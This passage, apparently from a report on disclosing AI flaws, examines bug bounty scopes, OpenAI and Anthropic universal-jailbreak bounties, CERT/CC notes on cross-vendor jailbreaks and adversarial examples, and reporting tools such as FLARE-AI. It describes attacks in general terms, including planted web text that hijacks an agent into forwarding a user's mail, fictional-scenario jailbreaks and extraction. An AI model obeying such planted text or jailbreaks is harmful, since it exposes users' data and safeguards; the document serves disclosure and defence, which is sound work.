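The counts that Piao and colleagues report are more useful than the percentages, which are calculated from very few mentions. Adversarial examples are "80%" in scope, or four mentions out of five. Even if each mention comes from a different company, only four of the 264 vendors, or 1.5%, explicitly invite reports of adversarial examples. The data poisoning percentage is also based on few mentions, with six of seven in scope. For some types, the study gives different percentages in different places. Hallucination, for example, is given as both 14% and 17%, while the table has one mention of seven in scope.

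Flaws are most often in scope when policies describe them by the damage they do. Of the 32 mentions that name a violated security goal, such as unauthorized access to data, 29 are in scope. Some policies accept prompt injection and others exclude it, but an injection that lets one customer read another's files is also an access problem, and a researcher would do well to report it as one. Jailbreaks are harder to describe this way because the attacker is usually the user, and nobody else's data is at stake.

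The vendors' reasons for excluding AI reports resemble the arguments over CVE identifiers. Eight vendors cite a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven say the model is behaving as expected. Huntr closed two reports about Ray's missing authentication on similar grounds. Five vendors object that the behavior can't be reproduced, four that the risk is low, and two that they can't patch it. Google gives two of these reasons for excluding jailbreaks, saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

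Google had a separate Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program in 2025 because, in its view, such risks are "often inherent to product features". Its security scope included extraction, since a model's architecture and weights can be valuable intellectual property. Extraction may do so well in the table because model theft harms the vendor directly, while patients may never find out that a model has output their records.

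Microsoft is one of the few vendors to define the altered inputs used in evasion, describing them as inputs that produce "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output from the model". The word "deterministic" could exclude many attacks. For example, a printed pattern that fools a road-sign classifier only from some distances would be dangerous on a road, but its finder might struggle to show that the result is deterministic.

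Only 33 of the bounties published rewards that apply to AI flaws. Twenty of them used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities. Of the 13 with a separate scale, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor's highest AI reward exceeded its highest reward for a traditional flaw. Microsoft changed its AI terms more often than any other vendor, mainly to revise how it assesses reports and sets rewards.

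Most of these terms are recent. Piao and colleagues used archived pages to trace 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. They date the next to 2020, when Asana, a project management software company, accepted reports of prompt injection. That date is surprisingly early, since they also say prompt injection became widely discussed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Seven companies changed their policies in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024.

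### Comparing the policies with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with reported harms. They took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database and linked about 320 of them to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these incidents and misinformation for 15%. Only 5% of the vendors accept reports about such content as vulnerabilities. Model theft and adversarial examples, which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft emphasize in their policies, each belong to a category with less than 10% of the incidents.

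The mismatch doesn't show that bounties reward the wrong things. The AI Incident Database depends heavily on news coverage, and a chatbot's false claim about a politician is much more likely to make the news than a copied model. Successful extraction may leave no visible victim, and a vendor can fix a data leak without anyone outside hearing of it. Many of the incidents also needed no attacker, so security bounties were never meant to catch them. The incidents do show that a person harmed by a model's biased or false output will rarely find a bounty that covers it.

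The researchers sorted 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, and more than half covered evasion, poisoning or extraction. Academics have therefore documented these model-level attacks extensively, but very few vendors say they want reports of them. A conference paper can describe evasion of image classifiers in general, without identifying a product, a version or a company willing to accept a report.

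Vendors were also slow to name the attacks in their policies. Researchers published the first extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly put extraction in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The gap for prompt injection was much shorter. A company could have accepted an extraction report earlier under its general terms, but a researcher in 2019 would have had no reason to expect payment for one.

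### OpenAI's security bounty and its CVE policy

TechTarget reported that OpenAI's security bounty initially paid $200 to $6,500 per flaw, with a maximum of $20,000. OpenAI later announced a large increase in the maximum for exceptional findings in *Security on the path to AGI*. Ordinary rewards rose sharply in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the API now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

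The largest figure comes from one of OpenAI's worked examples, not a payment. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives another, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for that flaw rises from $6,500 to $51,577, about 72% more than the $30,000 maximum base. OpenAI pays bonuses for loyalty to the program, taking part in short campaigns on new features, and report quality. A reproducible demonstration can add 15%. OpenAI applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and promised to make up the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days.

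A high reward doesn't guarantee a public record. OpenAI is a CNA, so it can assign CVE identifiers. Under its CVE policy, it will generally assign them for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not for those on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). If an account takeover depends on a fault in ChatGPT's servers, OpenAI could pay its finder more than $50,000 without adding anything to the CVE list. Microsoft, by contrast, would publish a record for a flaw in its own servers that it rated critical.

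Under the policy, OpenAI assigns identifiers only to flaws that are exploitable and important. It excludes misconfigurations, as well as jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses", which it asks people to report through safety channels. The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. Pogorelec notes that OpenAI's engineers now use the company's own models to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI may therefore find more flaws itself without recording them under this policy.

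If a flaw qualifies, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within three business days. Once it has confirmed the problem, it often reserves a CVE identifier and shares it with the researcher. After fixing or sufficiently mitigating the flaw, OpenAI agrees on a publication date with the researcher, links the CVE record to an advisory, and credits the researcher if they want.

Under an earlier version of the rules OpenAI published on Bugcrowd, researchers also had to keep vulnerability details confidential until its security team authorized their release. The team aimed to authorize release within 90 days of receiving a report, but the rules did not let researchers publish if it missed that target. TechTarget described the program at its launch as forbidding public disclosure. It explained that researchers dislike such terms because they lose credit for their work and vendors can patch flaws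 silently.

These terms make it harder to get a CVE identifier when the vendor declines to assign one. Under the CVE rules, another CNA may be able to take the case, but it must cite a public source in the record. The obvious source is the researcher's own account, which the bounty's rules bar her from publishing without OpenAI's permission. Delaying publication is reasonable while customers are still exposed, but there is much less reason for it after a server-side fix, which customers don't have to install.

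The same earlier rules excluded the content of a model's answers unless it led to a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. OpenAI explained that safety problems were not discrete bugs it could fix directly. It printed "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." above and below this part of the rules, which suggests that many people had been submitting jailbreaks. It also warned that running Python code inside ChatGPT's sandbox was an intended feature, and told researchers how to check whether they had escaped the sandbox.

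### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, which is a general technique that gets a model to answer many different forbidden questions. Most jailbreaks depend on how the user phrases a particular request. The companies look for universal jailbreaks that could extract harmful biological information.

Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by its current Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers across the set. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new one, depending on how detailed and accurate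 the answers are. It sends ordinary security flaws, such as SQL injection, to a separate reporting channel.

OpenAI had a similar bounty for its GPT-5.5 model. In July 2026, it made the bounty a continuing private program and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It may pay smaller amounts for partial successes. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until July 27, after which only GPT-5.6 remained, and the scope will change again later. Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement.

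These programs solve several problems that make jailbreaks hard to record. Each program targets a particular model with particular safeguards, the company decides in advance which answers violate its policy, and a fixed set of questions measures how well the technique works. A CNA would need much the same information to assess a jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have, or could easily compile, unusually good records of model-level flaws, but the agreements keep those records private.

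Under Anthropic's bug bounty terms, participants may reveal that the program exists and that they take part in it. They may not describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it, nor may they share the questions, details of the classifiers or information about the models they tested. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely, but it has no duty to publish anything.

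There is a good argument for keeping the techniques secret. A method that extracts dangerous biological information from one model may work on another company's model, so a fix by Anthropic does not make the method safe to publish. The questions could also help someone looking for that information. But that argument does not apply to everything the agreements cover. A company could publish how many universal jailbreaks researchers found in a year, which models they affected, and how long each one worked, without explaining how to repeat them.

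Anthropic also wants the program to be a central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Keeping these secret is less useful, because the people most likely to misuse them can already read them. However, those people may not know whether a jailbreak still works, and Anthropic has reason not to tell them.

### Agents and the OpenAI safety bounty

OpenAI opened a public safety bounty on March 25, 2026 for problems that could cause real harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities. The scope OpenAI (2026) describes includes attacker-written text that hijacks a victim's agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions or controls on automation. Reports of agents taking other harmful actions may qualify if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Staff from the safety and security bounties assess reports together and may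 move a report from one program to the other.

SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently. The agents in scope include the Atlas browser, Codex and the connectors that give ChatGPT access to other services. Jailbreaks remain outside the program, and OpenAI points researchers to private campaigns like the biological one. The program specifically excludes getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine.

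The table puts the four programs together.

| Program | What it pays for | Highest reward | Secrecy | CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in its products and services | $100,000 before bonuses | Until OpenAI permits release; an earlier version of the rules gave a 90-day target | For important flaws in distributed software; generally not for server-side flaws |
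| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account controls | $7,500 | The security bounty's rules, with additions | The same limits; none for jailbreaks or other policy bypasses |
| OpenAI biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | None under OpenAI's CVE policy |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even for resolved jailbreaks | No commitment to publish |

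The differences in rewards have little to do with how many people a flaw might affect. A universal biological jailbreak can earn nearly seven times as much as the best safety report about an agent. OpenAI evidently considers the possible harm much greater, and a universal jailbreak may also take much longer to find. Still, the difference gives a researcher who understands both fields a strong financial reason to work on biological jailbreaks, even though she can't publish the results.

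A safety report about an agent could also describe a vulnerability in the CVE sense. If planted text makes the Atlas browser send a user's email to a stranger, the attack compromises confidentiality, and OpenAI might move the report to the security bounty. The chance of a CVE record would then depend partly on whether the fault is in OpenAI's servers or in software that users installed.

### The rule that an attack must work half the time

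OpenAI's safety bounty accepts attacks in which planted text hijacks an agent only if the behavior is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Few vendors are this specific. Meta excludes behavior that "cannot consistently be reproduced" but does not specify how consistent it has to be.

Suppose text on a web page makes an agent forward its user's private mail in 10% of attempts. The attack fails OpenAI's test, but an attacker can repeat it. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

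The attempts may not be independent. The attack might always work on one user in ten, because of how those users have set up their agents, and never on anyone else. Repeating it against the same person would then not help the attacker. But if a thousand people's agents read the page, about a hundred would still forward the mail. A researcher testing only on her own account could not discover this, because she would see the attack succeed every time or not at all.

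#### Why a company might want the rule

A model's answers vary, so someone who tries hundreds of wordings will eventually get an alarming answer. If she reports a wording that worked only once, OpenAI's staff may spend days trying to reproduce a chance result. Unreliable reports take up staff time even for ordinary software. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many of them, according to Clubic.

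Reliable attacks also make it much easier to test a repair. If an attack worked half the time before a change and then fails seven times in a row, an engineer can be fairly confident that something has improved, since that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. For an attack that worked 10% of the time, she would need 44 failures in a row to be as confident, and she would have to repeat the test for every change she tried. Similarly, OpenAI says it rewards reliable demonstrations in its security bounty because they help engineers isolate a bug and find out when an attacker can exploit it.

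A published number is also fairer to researchers than a vague demand for consistency, because they can test an attack against the number before submitting it and then decide whether to improve it, report it elsewhere or give up.

#### What the rule leaves out

The 50% test does not depend on how much damage an attack does. An attack that makes an agent post an embarrassing message 60% of the time meets it, provided the message counts as a harmful action, but one that leaks a mailbox 10% of the time does not. Most people would want OpenAI to hear about the mailbox leak first. Failed attempts may also leave nothing for the victim to notice.

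OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many attempts to make when testing whether an attack meets the 50% threshold, and small tests are unreliable near it. In tests of ten attempts each, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at least five times in about 37% of tests, while one with a true rate of 60% would succeed fewer than five times in about 17%. A researcher and OpenAI could therefore both test honestly and disagree about whether the same attack qualifies. Their results could also differ because the success rate may change with the model, the agent's settings and the user's request.

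The rule may even delay some reports. A researcher who finds an attack with a 20% success rate has a reason to refine it until it reaches 50% before reporting it. In the meantime, OpenAI does not know about the problem, and the attack becomes more dangerous.

OpenAI has discretion to reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and there are discrete steps for fixing it. Hijacking an agent with planted text is a listed category, so a less reliable attack of this kind might have to qualify as something else, such as an ordinary security vulnerability.

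A better test would consider the success rate and the harm together. The researcher could report the number of attempts and successes, the model and settings, and what the agent did when the attack worked. OpenAI could demand a high success rate for minor effects and accept a much lower one for stolen data. Google already publishes separate assessments of impact and probability for AI reports, according to Piao and colleagues. Such a test would create more work for the people who check reports, and they would probably need to require a minimum number of attempts to rule out accidents.

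OpenAI can reasonably refuse to pay for an attack that it can't reproduce often enough to fix. But an administrator deciding whether to let an agent read her company's mail would want to know about an attack that works one time in ten, and she can't learn about it from a bounty program that rejects the report.

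## Coordinated disclosure when a flaw affects many vendors

A bug bounty covers one company's products, so a researcher with a jailbreak that works on eight companies' chatbots would have to report it eight times, under eight sets of rules. Some of the companies would reject it as out of scope. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling out the forms to notify a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

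She could instead send one report to a coordinator, an organization that accepts reports about anyone's products and contacts the affected vendors before publication. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), has done this work since 1988. The SEI added an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023.

### How CERT/CC handles a report

A case starts on VINCE, CERT/CC's web platform for reporting and coordinating vulnerabilities. According to Longpre and colleagues, the form has 23 to 29 fields, 13 of them required, and reporters can stay anonymous. CERT/CC asks whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, which helps it decide how urgent the case is, since secrecy no longer protects anyone once an attack is public.

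Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the report and work out who else is affected. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the SEI, says that a reporter may spot a problem in one model without checking whether other vendors share it. With ordinary software, a coordinator can often trace shared code. If ExampleServe's flaw were in a file-loading library, CERT/CC could look for other servers that use the same library. But two companies' chatbots may share no code that an outsider can see, so somebody has to try the jailbreak on each one.

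If the report warrants it, CERT/CC privately notifies the vendors, who can investigate, prepare a fix and send a statement. CERT/CC then publishes a vulnerability note, assigns CVE identifiers where they apply, and revises the note if more information arrives.

CERT/CC cannot repair the products itself, and its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives vendors a key role because they provide the fixes. If every vendor can estimate when its fix will be ready, the coordinator can propose a publication date that suits most of them. Coordinating many vendors was difficult even before chatbots, and Householder (2022) proposed a formal protocol for such cases in *Designing Vultron*.

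The published notes give little indication of how many AI reports CERT/CC receives. In the Federal News Network interview *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, the head of CERT said it had received numerous reports of attacks on AI systems, all still under embargo. They included attacks on supply chains and algorithms, and scans by people trying to learn about the models.

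### Two jailbreaks and eight chat services

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that David Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle reported. The first uses a fictional scenario, and the second approaches a forbidden subject indirectly. CERT/CC lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI as affected by the first, and all of these except Meta AI as affected by the second. Almost the same wording worked on every service, which CERT/CC interprets as a sign of a systemic weakness.

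CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on March 6, 2025. It notified Meta on March 18 and X, the company behind Grok, on April 8, and published the note on April 25. OpenAI had 50 days' notice and X had 17. Microsoft does not appear in the list of vendors' responses, although CERT/CC names Copilot as affected. Coordinators also discover affected vendors late in ordinary software cases, but those vendors can often adopt a patch that someone else has written, whereas X could not apply OpenAI's retraining to Grok.

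#### What the vendors answered

The only vendor statement in the note comes from DeepSeek. The reporter's example had apparently produced text that looked like DeepSeek's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that the model had invented the text, so no information had leaked. It considered the technique a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

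CERT/CC writes that it has not received a statement from any of the six other companies on the response list. Yet under "Solution" it writes that various affected vendors have provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some companies may have answered without agreeing to publication, but readers still cannot tell which services changed.

DeepSeek's reply also led to a misleading label. CERT/CC marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak and the other companies as "Unknown", although it describes all of them as affected in the text. DeepSeek had disputed what the jailbreak meant but did not deny that it worked.

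The problem is worse in the machine-readable version. CERT/CC explains in that file that its notes mainly identify vendors rather than products, and support only the statuses "known affected" and "known not affected". The file therefore has a single product entry, "DeepSeek Products", marked "known not affected". A security tool that read only the status fields would report DeepSeek as safe and show nothing about any other vendor. Google's products have the same status in the note on Keras model files, for a similar reason.

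#### No date for a fix

Kuszmar had also reported an earlier jailbreak that affected only OpenAI. Christopher Cullen wrote the CERT/CC notes on both flaws. The earlier note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), includes a reply in which OpenAI thanked Kuszmar and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks "while also maintaining the models' usefulness and task performance".

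Like DeepSeek, OpenAI promised general improvement rather than a specific fix by a set date. Its mention of usefulness helps explain why, since a model made to refuse more requests will also refuse more harmless ones, and the developer may not know how many until it tests the change. A coordinator who waits for a complete fix may never publish, but publishing on a fixed date may reveal a technique that still works. CERT/CC described the 2025 jailbreaks in general terms, which reduces this risk but makes it harder for customers to test their own service.

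A report can also become harder to verify because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a problem in a hosted service may not be reproducible after the vendor has dealt with it. If a jailbreak fails in May, a researcher who reported it in March cannot reinstall the March version to show that it worked. She needs to save her test results, and the coordinator needs to repeat the tests before contacting the vendor.

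CERT/CC's 2025 note does not include the model versions or the success rate on each service. Six weeks earlier, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had recommended that reports about a model's output include statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the undesirable output. Vendors could have compared such figures with their own results after a repair.

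### A vulnerability in the training method

Five years earlier, CERT/CC had published a note about a problem not tied to any particular vendor. In VU#425163, dated March 19, 2020, it warned that an attacker can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on examples, called the loss.

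CERT/CC describes this as a vulnerability in the algorithm and defines it mathematically. Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest expected loss. Finding the true minimum is often too difficult, so gradient descent settles for weights that are good enough, written θ̂. The trained network f then gives an input x the label y:

f(θ̂, x) = y

The network is vulnerable if an attacker can find a second input, x′, that is very close to x but gets a different label:

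distance(x, x′) < ε and f(θ̂, x′) = y′

Here ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and y′ can be any label the attacker likes. For the misread stop sign, x is the ordinary sign, x′ is the sign with the attacker's markings, and y′ is "speed limit".

The definition does not fix a value for ε, so it covers a very large class of systems, but a buyer cannot use it to tell which of two classifiers is safer. One classifier might misclassify a stop sign because of a few faint marks, and the other only after someone had covered half of the sign. Both could meet the definition with a suitable ε.

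CERT/CC gives three examples. An attacker can alter an audio clip so that a speech recognizer transcribes it as words the attacker chose, or wear special eyeglass frames so that a face recognizer identifies him as someone else. In March 2019, researchers showed on a closed course that stickers on the road could make a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. Such attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

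CERT/CC knew of no "specific practical solution" to the flaw. It recommended training the model on adversarial examples, which makes attacks considerably harder but not impossible, and surrounding the model with other defenses. It warned that cleaning up the input or hiding the gradient does not work against an attacker who knows about the defense.

Because the note does not describe any specific instance of the problem, CERT/CC notified no vendors and listed none. The note mentions Tesla only as an example. Vendors rarely reveal which algorithms they use, so CERT/CC could not have compiled a reliable list anyway. Readers have to find out whether a product contains such a classifier and what would happen if it made a mistake.

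The note's severity score is 0, but the score's components are blank. CERT/CC evidently did not score the note because the impact depends on what each classifier is used for. A program that sorts notes by severity would still put this one at the bottom.

The table compares the two notes with what a CVE record requires.

| | Misclassification note, 2020 | Shared jailbreaks note, 2025 | CVE record |
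|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A training method | Two techniques that work on several services | A vulnerability in at least one identified product |
| Vendors | None | Eight affected, with notification dates for seven | The supplier of each listed product |
| Vendors' replies | None | A separate entry for each of seven vendors, with DeepSeek's statement | No separate statement from each vendor; an objection can appear in the description |
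| Remedy | General defenses | Changes by unnamed vendors | May be missing |
| Severity | 0, with the components blank | "Low" on their own, with a higher risk because they affect many services | A score, if someone supplies one |

CERT/CC could publish the 2020 note without naming a product, and the 2025 note before vendors had agreed on whether the jailbreaks were vulnerabilities. Both notes are less useful to an administrator than a good CVE record, which would at least help her find the product in her inventory.

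Like the CVE record on MD5, the 2020 note concerns a specific, named procedure, gradient descent. Developers could replace MD5 with a stronger hash algorithm, but they have no comparable substitute for gradient descent.

### Whether AI flaws need a separate process

The people who handle AI reports at the SEI mostly want to extend the existing process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* lists the lessons McIlvenny and her colleague Touhill learned in AISIRT's first six months. The first was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", and another was that they occur throughout the system. McIlvenny still expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

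Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, consider machine-learning vulnerabilities "often fundamentally different" from those in other software. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that applying existing cybersecurity reporting methods to AI is "doomed to fail".

Bieringer and colleagues identify secrecy as one obstacle to disclosure. A programmer can usually share the few lines of code that contain a bug, but the owner of a model may have to reveal the model or its training data before an outsider can examine an attack properly. Attacks such as evasion are also generally not specific to one model, so a report about one system does not show which others are affected. It is often unclear who should take responsibility for the vulnerability, and researchers do not yet know which details a report needs before others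 can apply it to their own systems. Bieringer and colleagues expect AI agents to make these problems harder to solve. They propose that an independent third party oversee reporting and guide the organizations involved.

The groups disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. An unsafe file loader or an agent with too many permissions is part of an AI system, and an ordinary coordinator can handle either. Bieringer and colleagues are mainly concerned with evasion, poisoning and model theft.

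The 2025 jailbreaks fall between these two groups of cases. CERT/CC, already an independent third party, notified seven companies without needing to see anyone's weights, so "doomed to fail" is too strong for that part of the process. But CERT/CC could not explain why the same words worked on eight services. Without a known cause, nobody could tell whether another vendor's model was safe or which company was best placed to find a common fix.

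### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues developed the reporting tool FLARE-AI to reduce the work of notifying everyone affected. They first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Four were forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other eight, including those of CERT/CC, AVID and MITRE ATLAS, accept reports about any company's systems. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including developers, academics, coordinators and bounty platforms. Some security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

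Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's vulnerability form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database allow anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure. The forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 at MITRE ATLAS. Reporters wanted short forms, while the people who check reports wanted more detail.

Longpre and colleagues count eight reporting systems that coordinate across organizations, including forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Yet they found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The count therefore probably reflects stated policies more than what companies do when a jailbreak works on other developers' models too.

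#### How FLARE-AI works

Reporters using FLARE-AI first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing or sending it may be illegal.

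For other reports, only six fields are required, and the longest version has about 30. The tool suggests recipients based on the affected system and the type of flaw. It then produces a machine-readable JSON-LD file, so recipients can import the report without retyping it. The reporter can download the file and send it herself, or choose developers, coordinators and databases from a list. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

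Suppose a researcher finds that a jailbreak works on three companies' models. She describes it once, selects the three models, and sends the same report to all three developers and CERT/CC. This saves her several hours. CERT/CC can then look for other affected vendors, and some that she didn't know were affected may hear about the problem.

A short FLARE-AI report may only postpone the work, since CERT/CC's form requires more than twice as many fields. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients will need to ask follow-up questions, which an anonymous reporter who leaves no contact details could not answer.

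Sending one report to several kinds of organization could also disrupt a coordinator's timetable. CERT/CC may want to keep a jailbreak private while vendors work on it, but a public database exists to publish. Zhu and colleagues explain that FLARE-AI selects suitable developers, coordinators and databases in advance. If one recipient publishes immediately, the others lose the benefit of the embargo, so the tool needs a clear way to tell each recipient when it may publish.

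#### Whether anyone is using it

FLARE-AI was online as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. Anyone could complete the form and download a report, but the system delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Reporters had to send the file to most recipients on the list themselves.

FLARE-AI connects to several systems, including VINCE, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Reports that reach VINCE this way go through the usual review by CERT/CC and AISIRT, and could lead to a vulnerability note or a CVE identifier.

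Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. They improved the form after testing it with researchers, for example by adding "unknown" as an answer, but these researchers already knew how to find and describe a flaw. The experts also came mainly from North America and Europe.

### What AVID and MITRE ATLAS accept

A researcher may want to record a flaw even if no vendor is likely to act on it. AVID and MITRE ATLAS both accept reports about any company's AI system, but their requirements differ. The table uses the comparison by Longpre and colleagues.

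| | CERT/CC | AVID | MITRE ATLAS | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Incidents | All of these |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Required fields | 13 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Total fields | 23–29 | 13–19 | 53 | 17–30 |
| Coordinates with other organizations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allows public disclosure | Yes | Yes | No | Not listed |

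AVID covers the wider range of subjects. A contributor classifies a problem under security, ethics or performance. The security categories include adversarial examples, data poisoning, model theft and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). Ethics covers bias and misinformation, and performance covers problems such as a model losing accuracy because the world has changed since it was trained. AVID can therefore include model-level flaws that don't resemble software vulnerabilities.

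The contributor can also record the stage at which the problem arose, from planning to deployment. Krawczyk and colleagues write that AVID does not currently cover deployment, but the report they reproduce, on the biased film ratings, lists deployment as the stage. That report has a 2025 identifier but is based on a complaint tweeted in March 2022. AVID is useful for preserving such a finding, but an entry made three years later does not help anyone coordinate a response.

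AVID's small size limits its value as a record of what researchers know. In a later revision of their paper, Bieringer and colleagues counted 53 entries on June 25, 2025. They list AVID's sources as research papers and media coverage, while Krawczyk and colleagues describe entries that contributors submit. Both descriptions can be correct if most contributors write up findings that were already published.

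MITRE ATLAS collects incidents to learn how attackers operate against AI systems and which defenses work. Its 53-field form is better suited to a company that has suffered an attack and can describe how it unfolded, what it affected and how staff responded. A researcher with a single strange answer from a chatbot might have to leave many fields blank.

The ATLAS form does not lead to public disclosure, according to the comparison. This may encourage companies to report attacks they would rather not make public. MITRE also publishes case studies based on papers and media coverage, of which Bieringer and colleagues counted 31. A company's private report may therefore improve MITRE's understanding of attacks without giving the public anything to cite.

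### Legal terms and safe harbor

Testing a jailbreak may break a service's terms of use, and examining a protected program may raise copyright questions. Some vendors promise a safe harbor, which reduces the legal risk for researchers who follow their rules.

A company's promise to protect researchers who test its systems binds only that company. A researcher who tests the same jailbreak on eight services would need protection from all eight, and each might define acceptable testing differently. She could test only the services with good terms, but then the vendors with the worst terms would be the least likely to learn about the flaw. Reporting the flaw through CERT/CC does not solve this, because she has already done the testing by then.

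Bounty platforms have campaigned for better protection for researchers. Bugcrowd published an account by one of the 34 experts behind a 2025 proposal for standard legal protections, shared reporting systems and coordinated disclosure of AI flaws. Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* also supports stronger protection. Both platforms earn money from outside researchers' reports, so they benefit if more people feel safe submitting them. But the argument does not depend on their motives, because a researcher with no legal department has good reason to stay silent when a company's terms are unclear.

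Reporting anonymously gives a researcher some protection when a company has not promised any. But she may lose credit for her work, and the vendor might still identify her account from the prompts in the report. A researcher who isn't building a public reputation may accept the loss of credit more easily than an academic who needs to publish.

The law also gives researchers limited protection in some places. US copyright rules exempt certain security research, and Longpre and colleagues describe efforts by the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to protect researchers who use authorized disclosure procedures. But a company's safe harbor cannot excuse a crime. Someone who discovers that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may commit an offense by saving an example as evidence. Of the 12 systems in the comparison, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters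 specific guidance on this.

Companies also have legal worries. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), organizations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems, especially while there are no established norms for disclosing and managing them. Once a company receives a report, it can no longer claim ignorance if the flaw harms a customer, and it may not know how to repair a flaw in the model itself.

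Sharing a report with other companies can create further liability. Cybersecurity Dive describes this problem at Gold Eagle, a US government program that began in 2026 to coordinate software vulnerability repairs and is built around VINCE. The program's information sharing relies on liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. In February 2026, Congress extended the law only until the end of September, while the Trump administration asked for ten more years. Without those protections, a company's lawyers would have more reason to withhold a report that competitors could use.

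## Report volume and the checking of records in 2026

Before a weakness enters the public record, someone usually has to check whether a report is correct. In 2026, AI tools made it much easier to find software flaws and almost effortless to write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Some of the people who check reports began to demand more evidence, while others stopped accepting reports or checked fewer records.

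### How fast the CVE list grew

The CVE list gained 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). In February, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, forecast about 50,000 for 2026. Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, expected 70,135.

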